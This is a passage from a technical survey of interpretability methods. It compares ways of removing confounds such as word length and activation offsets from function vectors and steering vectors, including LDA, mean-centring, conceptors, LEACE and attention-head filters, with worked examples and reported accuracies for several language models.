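Unseen relations are a harder test and more relevant to the original search for crystals. LDA needs labels, so it can't discover relations that no one has labelled. It could still help if the same distractors affect all relations, as Li and colleagues imply by calling them global. One could then learn the distractors from known relations and remove them before searching for new ones. The standard LDA projection isn't suitable because it keeps only the directions that separate the known relations, and might discard the direction of a new one. A better method would find the directions with the most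 within-group scatter and project out only those.

Neither test checks whether the model links each country to its own capital. As an earlier example showed, the difference vectors of mismatched pairs can also be nearly parallel if countries and capitals lie in separate regions. LDA is particularly vulnerable to this because shuffling the capitals among the countries doesn't change the mean difference vector, which is the mean of the capitals minus the mean of the countries. S_B therefore stays the same, and only S_W can change. LDA might separate country-to-capital pairs from English-to-French pairs almost as well when every capital is wrong. Comparing the silhouette scores of correct and mismatched pairs would show how much the pairing contributes.

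### From activations to SAE features and model outputs

Li and colleagues saw the improvement after LDA in model activations, while the original question was about SAE features. The two are often close in early layers, so the result may carry over to SAE features, but they don't report finding crystals among SAE directions after removing distractors. In deeper layers, SAE features often represent something broader than a single token, and word length may not be the main distractor there.

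The evidence is also only geometric, with no injection test before or after LDA. Better-aligned vectors could still be worse at making the model name a capital, because the projection removes nearly all the dimensions of the residual stream, including any components that every relation shares and needs.

The directions that LDA finds are also not necessarily good directions to inject. They are chosen to separate groups, which can require giving weight to a coordinate that has nothing to do with the difference between them. Suppose that two relations differ only in meaning, by (2, 0), and that meaning and length vary together within each relation:

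S_W = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. LDA then gives w ∝ (1, −0.9). Subtracting most of the length coordinate cancels much of the noise in the meaning coordinate, so w is a good direction for telling the relations apart. But adding w to the residual stream would also make a large change along the length direction, which is not part of either relation's mean difference.

A fair injection test would therefore average the difference vectors of a relation, project the average onto the space that LDA keeps, and inject the result, rather than w itself, at the same layers as the original average. Because projection shortens a vector, researchers should rescale the projected and original averages to the same length or search for the best injection strength for each. If the test word pairs were not used to fit LDA, any gain in zero-shot accuracy would be evidence that removing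 distractors improves causal quality.

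## Subtracting the average activation

Mean-centring is a simpler method than LDA, and researchers have tested it using injection. It subtracts the average activation over general text from a task's average activation. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a general way to improve vectors that change a model's behaviour, and used function vectors as one of three test cases.

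### Activations sit away from the origin

In many language models, activation vectors have a large component in common, so they lie to one side of the origin. This property is called anisotropy. If the vectors instead pointed equally in all directions, their average over many texts would be close to zero, and two picked at random would be nearly orthogonal.

A simple model shows how to detect it. Suppose that every activation is the sum of a fixed offset b and a part v that varies from token to token. If the varying parts all have the same length and are orthogonal to b and to each other, the cosine similarity between two activations is

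cos(b + v, b + v′) = |b|² / (|b|² + |v|²)

If the offset b is three times as long as the varying part, the cosine between the two tokens' activations is 0.9, even though they share only the offset. After subtracting b, the cosine is 0.

Jorgensen and colleagues measured the average cosine between activations on samples of web text. In all four sizes of GPT-2, it was above zero throughout the residual stream, although in the two largest it started low and rose over the first few layers. The outputs of the attention layers were also offset from zero, but by less. The average cosine was high in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and much lower in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Centring may therefore help some models more than others.

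The offset can also be concentrated in a few coordinates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* cites a 2021 finding that a single coordinate accounts for about 76% of the expected cosine between two random tokens in GPT-2's final layer. Such coordinates dominate measures of similarity but contribute little to the model's behaviour.

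### From a task average to the task's own part

Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation from a dataset that demonstrates some behaviour as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the vector for the behaviour, αᵢ is how strongly it is present in activation i, b is the offset that all of the model's activations share, and vᵢ is the part specific to activation i. For the task of naming capitals, f would be the function vector, and vᵢ would include the countries in prompt i.

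The average over n activations is

μ(task) = ᾱf + b + v̄

where ᾱ and v̄ are the averages of αᵢ and vᵢ. If the vᵢ are independent and have a mean of zero, v̄ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and its typical length falls in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 prompts, it is about a tenth as long as a single vᵢ. The offset doesn't shrink, because it is the same in every term. The task average therefore converges to αf + b, where α is the limit of ᾱ, and adding more prompts can't remove b.

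To estimate b, Jorgensen and colleagues average the activations over general text, in which no single behaviour should dominate. Subtracting this average leaves

μ(task) − μ(general) ≈ αf

Jorgensen and colleagues estimated the average activation from 200 short documents in an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, which requires neither labels nor examples of an opposite behaviour. Some earlier methods subtracted an opposite, as in "love" minus "hate". This also cancels b, and Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that these methods may have been centring implicitly. Naming capitals has no obvious opposite, so explicit centring is useful for function vectors.

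The offset is easy to see in one example from Jorgensen and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 write 200 stories in each of three genres and averaged GPT-2 XL's layer 29 activations over each set. Without centring, the logit lens gave the same top five words for fantasy, science fiction and sport: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sport.

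### Why injecting the offset can do harm

The residual stream of a new prompt already contains the offset b. Injecting αf + b adds a second copy, and a stronger injection adds several. Transformer layers normalise the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so a longer offset shrinks the stream's other components.

Suppose the three coordinates stand for the task, the offset and the query. Let f be (1, 0, 0), b be (0, 3, 0), and the residual stream before injection be (0, 3, 1). Adding f gives (1, 3, 1), which has a length of 3.32. Adding f + b gives (1, 6, 1), which has a length of 6.16. The table shows the task and query coordinates divided by the vector's length, for three injection strengths.

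| Strength | Task, centred | Query, centred | Task, uncentred | Query, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

Without centring, the task coordinate can't exceed 0.32, however strong the injection, and the query coordinate shrinks towards zero as the strength increases. Later layers can ignore the offset coordinate, but the normalisation has already shrunk the task and query coordinates. In this example, tuning the injection strength can't make up for a large offset.

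### A fixed offset is not a direction of variation

Centring removes much less than projection does. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is a word's length in letters plus an offset of 20, so that words of 4, 6 and 11 letters have the values 24, 26 and 31. Subtracting the mean, 27, gives −3, −1 and 4. These values are as far apart as before, whereas projecting out the coordinate would set all three to zero.

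For difference vectors, centring has no effect at all. If m is the average activation, then

(b − m) − (a − m) = b − a

where a and b are the representations of two words, as in earlier sections. The parallelograms that Li and colleagues studied would look exactly the same after centring. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) makes the same point about vectors computed as the difference between two average activations, since any constant offset cancels in the subtraction.

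Subtracting the average activation over general text also leaves in any features that all of a task's prompts share but general text lacks, such as the list format or a constant change in word length. The decomposition has no separate term for these features because it assumes that everything other than f and b averages out. Subtracting an average over prompts for other tasks would remove the list format, but not features specific to one task's answers.

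### What centring did in GPT-J

Jorgensen and colleagues applied centring to the layer average, the simple baseline that Todd and colleagues had tried before turning to attention heads. They used the six main tasks and the zero-shot test from Todd and colleagues' work. At layer 15 of GPT-J, centring raised the mean accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from the country-to-capital and English-to-French tasks, while antonyms, capitalising, past tense and plurals improved only slightly.

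Centring brought no gain at some layers. Jorgensen and colleagues had expected it to help most where anisotropy is strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers didn't predict where it helped, so their explanation is less certain than the result. They ran the function vector experiment only on GPT-J, which is strongly anisotropic, so the gain may be smaller in models such as Llama 2.

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) repeated the comparison for each task at every layer and at eight injection strengths from 0.5 to 5, with and without centring. Each accuracy is an average over five runs with 1,000 test queries each. The table gives the best accuracy for each method on five of the six tasks, leaving out plurals. It includes conceptors, which the next subsection explains.

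| Method, GPT-J | Antonyms | Capitalising | Country to capital | English to French | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20.54% | 93.16% | 32.04% | 18.88% | 69.66% |
| Addition, centred | 31.20% | 95.00% | 63.90% | 34.32% | 83.32% |
| Conceptor | 52.14% | 96.68% | 81.62% | 59.02% | 91.56% |
| Conceptor, centred | 52.82% | 96.26% | 85.32% | 61.32% | 91.88% |

Centring improved addition on all five tasks and doubled accuracy on the country-to-capital task. The uncentred vector was also used at its best layer and strength, so a poor choice of either can't explain the gain. This fits the idea that tuning can't undo the damage from a large offset. Postmus and Abreu also found gains of 11 points on antonyms and 14 on past tense, two tasks on which Jorgensen and colleagues had found only minor improvements at layer 15.

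Postmus and Abreu drew the word pairs for extraction and testing from the same dataset and don't describe keeping them apart, which weakens the test. For country to capital, they filled 100 prompts with 1,000 pairs, drawn with replacement from roughly 200 countries. About 99% of the countries would appear in at least one prompt, so the 63.90% mostly measures accuracy on countries already used to build the vector. Both the centred and the uncentred vector had this advantage, so the difference between their accuracies is more trustworthy than either figure.

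*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that mean-centring improves the accuracy of function vectors. This is true if "function vector" is used broadly, but both studies centred the plain layer average, not Todd and colleagues' sum of head outputs. The published accuracies also can't be used to rank the methods, because Todd and colleagues counted only queries that GPT-J answers correctly with ten examples, whereas Postmus and Abreu sampled from the whole dataset. In Todd and colleagues' own comparison, at layer 9, the head-based vector did far better than the uncentred layer average. The layer average does much better at later layers, so that result doesn't show how the head-based vector would compare with a centred average at layer 15.

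### Conceptors

Averaging a hundred activations reduces them to a single point. This discards information about how they vary around that point and which coordinates tend to be large together. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps this information. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 to control recurrent neural networks, and Postmus and Abreu later applied them to function vectors.

Let X be a matrix with one row for each of the n task activations, and let R = XᵀX/n. For any unit vector u, the number uᵀRu is the average squared component of the activations along u. The conceptor is

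C = R(R + γ⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and γ is a setting called the aperture. C has the same principal directions as R. If the average squared component along one of them is λ, then C multiplies that component by

λ / (λ + γ⁻²)

One of the values Postmus and Abreu tried is γ = 0.05, which gives γ⁻² = 400. The conceptor then keeps 90% of the component along a direction with λ = 3,600, half along one with λ = 400, and 1% along one with λ = 4. Postmus and Abreu call this a soft projection because an ordinary projection multiplies each component by either 0 or 1. One can picture a task's activations as occupying an ellipsoid, and the conceptor as pulling other activations towards it.

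The intervention multiplies where the earlier ones added. With a strength β, it replaces the residual stream at the last token by

h ← βCh

C keeps what the new prompt's activation has in common with the task's activations and shrinks or removes the rest. Because R is computed from 100 activations, at most 100 directions can have a λ above zero. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so C removes at least 3,996 of them completely.

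Conceptors did better than addition on every task in both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J, the uncentred conceptor beat even the centred vector by 25 points on English to French and 21 on antonyms. Postmus and Abreu tried 24 combinations of aperture and strength for conceptors at each layer and only 8 strengths for addition, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The overlap between extraction and test pairs is a bigger concern, since a matrix can retain more about particular words than a single vector.

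Centring changed the conceptor's accuracy by between −0.4 and 3.7 points. A likely reason is that multiplying by C doesn't add a second copy of the offset b. All the task activations contain b, so λ is large along its direction, and C leaves the copy already in the residual stream almost unchanged.

A conceptor discards nearly all dimensions, much as LDA does, but it isn't a way of removing confounds. LDA gives a low weight to directions that vary within a relation, whereas a conceptor keeps any direction along which the task's activations are large, even if it is unrelated to the task. If word length varied strongly among the activations, LDA would tend to suppress it and a conceptor would tend to keep it. The conceptor works much better than a vector, which suggests that some of this variation is useful, perhaps because it carries information about the query.

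### Subtracting what each head would normally output

In September 2026, Adler and colleagues applied a similar subtraction to head-based vectors. They predict what each head would output anyway from its behaviour on ordinary text, and subtract this from its average output on the task's prompts. In the notation used earlier, the remainder for head j in layer ℓ on task t is

r(ℓ,j,t) = ā(ℓ,j,t) − â(ℓ,j)

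where ā is the head's average output at the final colon of the task's prompts, and â is its predicted average output at a colon in general. They call r the head's task-specific deviation. Adding up the deviations of the chosen heads gives a function vector.

The prediction is a mean-field approximation, which replaces the details of individual contexts with averages:

â(ℓ,j) = Σ over w of P(w)V(c(w))

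Here w runs over the tokens in the vocabulary, and P(w) is the average share of attention the head gives to token w when attending from a colon. c(w) is the average representation of w at that layer, and V(c(w)) is what the head would output if it attended only to c(w). Adler and colleagues estimated these averages from up to two million tokens of web text. They used a separate term for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, one for the first position in the text, and one for all remaining tokens.

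This baseline is more specific than the one used in mean-centring because it is a head's average output at colons rather than at all tokens. Subtracting it therefore also removes much of what the colon itself contributes, but not the effect of a list of word pairs, because most colons in web text don't follow such a list.

Adler and colleagues tested the vectors on Gemma 2 2B with six tasks: antonyms, country to capital, past tense, country to language, country to currency, and English to French. Each task had 60 word pairs. They split each task's pairs three times, with 20 for extraction and 40 for testing, so each accuracy below is based on 120 answers to zero-shot prompts. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 3 to 9 percentage points on either side.

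They also compared choosing ten heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues do, with choosing ten by the length of r. For each set, they injected either the sum of the raw average outputs or the sum of the deviations. They used the same injection layer and strength for every method.

| Task | Causal heads, raw average | Causal heads, deviation | Large-deviation heads, raw average | Large-deviation heads, deviation |
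|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |
| Mean | 38% | 58% | 42% | 39% |

With the causal heads, which Todd and colleagues' method uses, subtracting the baseline helped on five tasks and made no difference on the sixth, and the mean rose by 20 points. The test pairs were not used to extract the vectors. This is direct evidence that a head-based vector can contain an offset that makes it less effective.

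With the large-deviation heads, the subtraction didn't help on any task and lowered the mean by almost four points, possibly because choosing heads with a large r tends to select those whose task output is already much larger than the baseline, so removing the baseline changes little. The failures on capitals and currencies come from the choice of heads, since both vectors failed there.

Using the same injection strength throughout can favor either the raw average or the deviation, because subtracting a baseline changes a vector's length. When Adler and colleagues added each head's vector at that head's own layer, the advantage of deviations with the causal heads fell from 20 points to about 11. On currencies, this change alone raised the accuracy of the raw average from 7% to 53%. Part of the harm therefore seems to depend on where the vector enters the model, not only on what it contains.

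In GPT-2 small, subtracting the average activation changed the model's answers but didn't produce a working function vector. With the raw average for the country-to-capital task, the model never named a capital city. With the deviation vector, it named one in response to all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one.

In GPT-J, however, the raw average and the deviation worked about equally well. Adler and colleagues used the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had published and added each vector at its own head. For this model, they measured the baseline directly, as each head's average output at 241 colons in web text. On antonyms, the raw average scored 86% and the deviation 85%. Both scored 76% on capitals and 100% on past tense. Antonyms and capitals left room for improvement.

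GPT-J is also the model in which centring doubled the layer average's accuracy on country to capital. This is probably because the layer average includes the whole residual stream, offset included, whereas selecting heads by their causal effect leaves out most of the offset. If so, centring and head selection partly solve the same problem, and the gain from centring the layer average can't simply be added to the gain from head selection. In Gemma, head selection seems to remove less of the offset, since centring still helped the causal heads considerably.

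## Other ways to remove unwanted directions

Subtracting an average removes only what all the vectors share, whereas LDA removes everything except the few directions that best separate labelled relations. Several other methods fall in between, removing one to a few dozen directions. They choose these directions using the variance of reference data, labels for the confound, or the words that a vector promotes. A related method filters vectors through the weights of the model's attention heads. Most of these methods come from work on other kinds of vectors, so it isn't obvious how much carries over to function vectors.

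### Removing the top principal components

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, noticed two properties of word vectors from word2vec and several similar methods. The vectors share a common average, roughly a sixth to a half as long as a typical vector. After subtracting it, much of what remains lies in about 8 of the 300 dimensions. Their method removes both the average μ and the top D principal components u₁, …, u_D of the whole vocabulary:

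v′ = (v − μ) − Σ over i of ((v − μ)·uᵢ)uᵢ

As a rule of thumb, D, the number of components removed, is a hundredth of the number of dimensions, so about 3 for vectors with 300. Removing the strongest components is unusual, because noise reduction normally discards the weakest. But Mu and Viswanath found that the strongest ones largely reflect how frequent a word is, which indicates little about its meaning.

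The processed vectors agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons, and the correlation rose by 0.017 on average. Accuracy on analogies barely changed, rising from 72.9% to 73.4% for word2vec and from 76.9% to 77.2% for GloVe, a similar method. Mu and Viswanath suggest this is because analogies subtract one word's vector from another's, which already cancels much of what the processing removes.

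Subtracting one word's vector from another cancels the average completely, but it cancels a component only if the two words have similar scores on it. Word frequency may cancel for many pairs, but length clearly doesn't in Gemma, since it dominates the difference vectors at layer 0. Removing the right component might therefore help difference vectors in a language model more than it helped in word2vec.

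Much depends on which data the components come from. In the earlier example with two capital pairs and two translation pairs, the first principal component of the difference vectors was (0.58, −0.81), a mixture of meaning and length. Projecting it out leaves one dimension, in which the pairs have these positions:

| Pair | Position after removing the first component |
|---|---|
| Austria → Vienna | 0.72 |
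| Switzerland → Bern | −0.49 |
| lie → mensonge | −0.02 |
| bread → pain | −0.91 |

The Swiss pair is now closer to both translations than to the Austrian pair, so the operation made the geometry worse. If the component came from data in which length varied while the relation stayed fixed, it would be (0, 1), and projecting it out would leave only meaning.

### Taking the components from neutral text

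One source of such data is text unrelated to the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. Later that year, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the geometric part of their study using Gemma 2 27B and reported some results both with and without the clean-up step.

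Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. An emotion's vector is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. They found that confounds unrelated to emotion could influence how strongly text activates these vectors, so they recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, took enough top principal components to explain 50% of the variance, and projected them out of every emotion vector.

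Sofroniew and colleagues did not publish their neutral dialogues, so Hollowell generated 500 new ones with the same prompt. In Gemma, the projection removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance. Removing that much from vectors with 4,608 dimensions would take about 830 random directions. The raw emotion vectors must therefore overlap substantially with the directions along which neutral text varies, unless half of the variance in neutral text is spread over hundreds of components.

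Hollowell tested the geometry by computing the principal components of the emotion vectors and comparing them with human ratings of 45 emotions. The first component should correlate with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second with arousal (how activated a person feels). The table shows the correlations at layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and for the token embeddings.

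| Measure | Raw vectors | Cleaned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Arousal, layer 31 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Valence, embeddings | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Arousal, embeddings | 0.282 | 0.179 |

Three of the four correlations improved, but the gains at layer 31 are small. With only 45 emotions, the 95% confidence interval for the cleaned valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85. The correlation for arousal in the embeddings dropped. The clean-up may have removed useful information, or it may have changed the order of the components, since the test measures arousal only in the second one. At many layers of Gemma, arousal is spread over the second and third components.

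The cleaned vectors still respond to irrelevant features. When Hollowell ran them on 47,274 documents, 90 of the 171 vectors had their highest activation on a number, a punctuation mark, a function word or whitespace. For 36 of them, it was a number, usually the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1" that anonymises a person's name. Random directions peaked on such tokens more often (66%, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in the same test), so part of the problem is not specific to emotion vectors. The passages around the peaks were mostly emotional, even when the peak token was not.

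The same formula works for any vector in the residual stream, including a head-based function vector or the average of a relation's difference vectors. For difference vectors, the reference data could be the representations of random words, whose lengths vary widely. If length is among the top components of these representations, projecting out those components would remove a constant change in length, such as the extra letter in regular plurals, whereas averaging and mean-centring cannot.

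The method is riskier if the reference data also vary along directions that the task uses. Sofroniew and colleagues could ask for dialogues without emotional content, but ordinary text often mentions countries and cities. One of its strongest components could therefore separate kinds of places, and projecting that component out might weaken a country-to-capital vector.

Neither study tested the clean-up on function vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with emotion vectors, but Hollowell compared only the geometry of raw and cleaned vectors. It's therefore an open question whether the clean-up would raise a function vector's zero-shot accuracy.

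### Erasing a labelled confound

If the confound is known, least-squares concept erasure can target it directly, whether or not it appears among the top components. Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced this method in *LEACE* (2023). It takes a set of vectors, each labeled for the confound, and removes all linear information about the label while changing the vectors as little as possible. LDA, by contrast, needs labels for the relations.

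Erasing "all linear information" about a label means that no linear predictor can then predict the label from the vector better than one that always gives the same answer. Belrose and colleagues proved that, for categorical labels, this is true exactly when every category has the same average vector. The intuition is that a linear predictor's average output for a category depends only on that category's average vector, so when the averages are equal, its average output is the same for every category. The averages are equal exactly when no coordinate of the vectors has any covariance with the labels.

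Many transformations meet this condition, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change. It whitens the data, projects out the directions that covary with the label, and then undoes the whitening. If the label is a single number z, such as a token's length, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where μ is the average vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with z. The expression cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the best linear prediction of how far the token's length is from the average. LEACE therefore predicts the length from the vector and subtracts a corresponding multiple of c.

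This differs from the projections described so far, which remove everything along a direction. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for capitals and −1 for countries, and the second equals the first plus 1 if the name is long, or the first minus 1 if it is short. With equal numbers of all four kinds of name, c is (0, 1), and the best prediction of length is the second coordinate minus the first.

| Name | Original vector | Second coordinate projected out | After LEACE |
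|---|---|---|---|
| Long capital | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Short capital | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Long country | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Short country | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both operations remove the effect of length, but LEACE causes half the mean squared change that the ordinary projection does. It also preserves the average step from country to capital, which is (2, 2), while the projection shortens it to (2, 0). This helps with relations that lie partly along the length direction, such as the plural.

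LEACE loses this advantage if length and the relation are correlated in the data. If every capital were short and every country long, erasing length would also erase the difference between capitals and countries. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant called SPLINCE, which removes the same linear information but preserves the covariance between the vectors and a second label for the task. SPLINCE could help when length and the relation partly overlap, but no method could separate them if they overlapped completely, because the two labels would carry the same information.

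### Applying LEACE to token length

Length is a convenient label, since a program can count the characters in every token. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, far more than the 2B model's residual stream has dimensions, so overfitting is much less of a risk than with LDA. One could run the tokens through the model, compute μ, Σ and c at the chosen layer, and apply the formula to the words of each pair. LEACE multiplies a vector by a matrix P and adds a constant, and the constant cancels in a difference:

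b′ − a′ = P(b − a)

The same P therefore cleans every difference vector without using information about the relations. If length is represented as a single number, P removes one dimension, so any improvement in the parallelograms would be due to that dimension alone. This would test Li and colleagues' explanation much more cleanly than LDA does.

The length label can be a number or a category. If it is a number, LEACE removes one direction, and its guarantee covers only linear predictions judged by squared error. Tokens of different lengths could then still have different average vectors if the model represents length along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. Treating each length from 1 to 14 characters as its own category would make all 14 averages equal but would remove up to 13 dimensions. A nonlinear network like Hiraoka and Okazaki's might still recover length from other patterns,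 such as how widely the vectors for each length spread out.

In one experiment, Belrose and colleagues used the method to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often an existing classifier correctly recognised men's and women's professions also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. They did not test the method on length.

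However, when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for men and women over the whole dataset, but not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes between erasing a label globally and erasing it within each group of a task. Similarly, erasing length across the vocabulary doesn't guarantee that it no longer affects country names, so it is worth checking the result on the relation's own words.

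Another experiment removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. The researchers measured prediction quality in bits per byte of text, where a higher number is worse. Llama 7B scored 0.69 normally, 0.69 after losing a random subspace of the same size, and 1.73 after LEACE removed the part-of-speech information. It scored 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its overall frequency.

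Both methods remove part of speech, so much of the extra damage from SAL must come from other information that it removes. If researchers had used SAL alone, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech. Similarly, when a projection changes a function vector's accuracy, the change may come from removing the confound or from removing something else along the same direction. Removing a random subspace of the same size is a useful control, but it can't distinguish between these two causes. In this experiment, random removal did no measurable harm to Llama 7B, even though SAL caused far more damage than LEACE.

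### Projecting out particular output words

A vector can also make a model repeat a word that often appears when people do the task. Xu (2026) observed this in *From Geometry to Behavior* with a vector that makes models explain things by analogy. The vector is the average activation on prompts such as "Explain bar codes using an analogy" minus the average on prompts such as "Explain bar codes technically". It changes the style of an answer instead of producing a specific word. Xu injects it much like a function vector, but adds it at every position in the text.

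At an injection strength of 1, the vector worked well in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for their analogies, their fluency and whether they addressed the question, and a combined score rose from 3.22 to 3.94. At a strength of 2 with no clean-up, Gemma got stuck repeating "imagine", which appeared 37 to 40 times, compared with at most twice without injection.

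This seems to happen because the vector points partly towards the output direction for "Imagine", the row of the unembedding matrix that produces the word's score. The component along this direction was 10.27% of the vector's length in Gemma and 7.68% in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's figure corresponds to a cosine of about 0.10, which in its 3,584 dimensions is about six standard deviations above the average for random directions. Anything added to the residual stream can reach the output directly, and doubling the injection strength doubles the push towards "Imagine".

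Xu projected the output directions of "Imagine" and five other words ("think", "analogy", "like", "similar" and "metaphor") out of the vector. This shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%. At a strength of 2, it reduced repetitions of "Imagine" by 92% in Gemma, to between 3 and 6, and by 75% in Llama, from 4 to 1.

This is direct evidence from injection that projecting out a confounding direction can improve a vector's effect, but the projection prevents one kind of failure without widening the range of useful strengths by much. At strengths between 0.5 and 1, where the vector works best in Gemma, the original and cleaned versions performed about equally well. At strengths of 3 or more, the model sometimes looped on "Okay" or "picture" instead. Even the cleaned vector's scores dropped sharply in the Gemma models at strengths of 1.5 or more.

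The small loss of length doesn't support Xu's interpretation that the vector mostly represents the idea of an analogy, because six directions out of 3,584 would normally account for very little of any vector. The loops on "Okay" and "picture" suggest that the rest includes other words or the general style of the prompts.

The paper's formula also subtracts the vector's projection onto each word's direction separately, which is correct only if these directions are orthogonal. Words such as "like" and "similar" may well have overlapping directions, in which case the formula subtracts the shared part twice. For example, if the two words' directions are the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the original vector is (1, 0), subtracting both projections gives (−0.64, −0.48), which points away from both words instead of being orthogonal to them. Projecting out a set of orthogonal directions that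 span the same space fixes this.

With function vectors, it is hard to decide which words are unwanted. For example, Todd and colleagues' country-to-capital vector promotes the names of several famous capitals. Removing these names' output directions might make the model less likely to give a famous capital as a wrong answer, but it could also make correct answers less likely. The risk of losing correct answers is probably greater for English to French, where a substitute vector that only promoted the same output words did almost as well as the original.

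### Filtering through the model's own attention heads

The last method draws on earlier research into how language models repeat text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified two kinds of attention heads. Token heads copy text one token at a time. Concept heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the tokenizer splits it into several tokens.

To find the concept heads, the researchers used words like "waxwing", which Llama 2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contains random tokens followed by the word, and then repeats the random tokens. At the last repeated token, the next token should be "w". They copied one head's output at this position into a run on a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens, and measured how much more likely "ax" became as the token after "w". A head that makes "ax" more likely is probably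 carrying information about the whole word. For token heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the probability of the immediate next token.

When Feucht and colleagues disabled the top concept heads in Llama 2 7B, the model got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling the token heads had the opposite effect. With 32 of them disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word. The division is less clear for single-token words, since token heads may also help with their meaning.

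*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* turns the concept heads into a filter. What a head writes when it attends to a vector x is OVx, where V and O are the head's value and output matrices. The filter adds up these matrices for the top 80 concept heads:

L = Σ over the chosen heads of OV

Each word's representation x then becomes Lx, and the difference vector b − a becomes L(b − a). The method needs no labels for relations or confounds, but finding the heads requires running the model many times.

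The test is whether Athens − Greece + China is closer to Beijing than to any other word in the dataset. The paper reports 47% accuracy with the original vectors and 80% with the filtered ones. On capital cities, the filtered vectors did as well as the model does when given five examples. On some other tasks, the wrong answers were often one of the three input words, so the test evidently allowed these as answers, which makes it stricter than the usual analogy test.

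A control used the sum over all attention heads instead of the chosen 80. The chosen heads did better on most tasks, so the improvement doesn't come simply from multiplying by attention weights. The best filter also depended on the relation. Concept heads worked better for capitals and family words, where spelling is a confound, while token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding", where it is the main content. Noun plurals worked with either filter, but verb forms like "searches" worked only with token heads.

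The filter stretches some directions, shrinks others, and can also rotate the vectors, so it isn't strictly a projection onto a subspace, despite the paper's title. Each head's matrix has a rank of at most 128 and would discard most of the 4,096 dimensions on its own. But the sum of 80 such matrices has full rank, so no direction disappears completely.

Most of those dimensions, however, seem to matter little. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each with a size called its singular value. Keeping only the filter's 256 largest parts and setting the rest to zero didn't reduce accuracy. In these tests, the filter therefore acts roughly like a map onto a 256-dimensional space.

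The paper doesn't measure whether the filter removes word length. One could check by training a model to predict word length from the vectors before and after filtering. The paper also tests only the geometry of the vectors. An injection test would require choosing where in the model to add the filtered vector, which isn't obvious because the filter mixes heads from different layers.

### How the methods compare

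The table lists what each method needs and how it can go wrong. The column on testing describes the studies discussed here.

| Method | Labels needed | What it removes | How researchers tested it | How useful information can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal components of the vocabulary | None | The average and a few strongest directions | Geometry of word vectors, and accuracy of text classifiers | A strong direction may be part of the relation |
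| Principal components of neutral text | None, but someone must choose neutral text | Directions that explain 50% of the neutral variance | Geometry of emotion vectors | Neutral text may vary along directions that the task uses |
| LEACE | The confound, such as each token's length | All linear information about the label | Classifiers, and erasing part of speech while the model runs | The confound and the relation may be correlated |
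| Output-word directions | A list of unwanted words | One direction per word | Injection of an analogy vector | The words may be correct answers |
| Concept-head filter | None, but needs a search for the heads | Nothing completely, though it shrinks many directions | Geometry of word analogies | The relation may depend on spelling |

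## Prompt format as a confound

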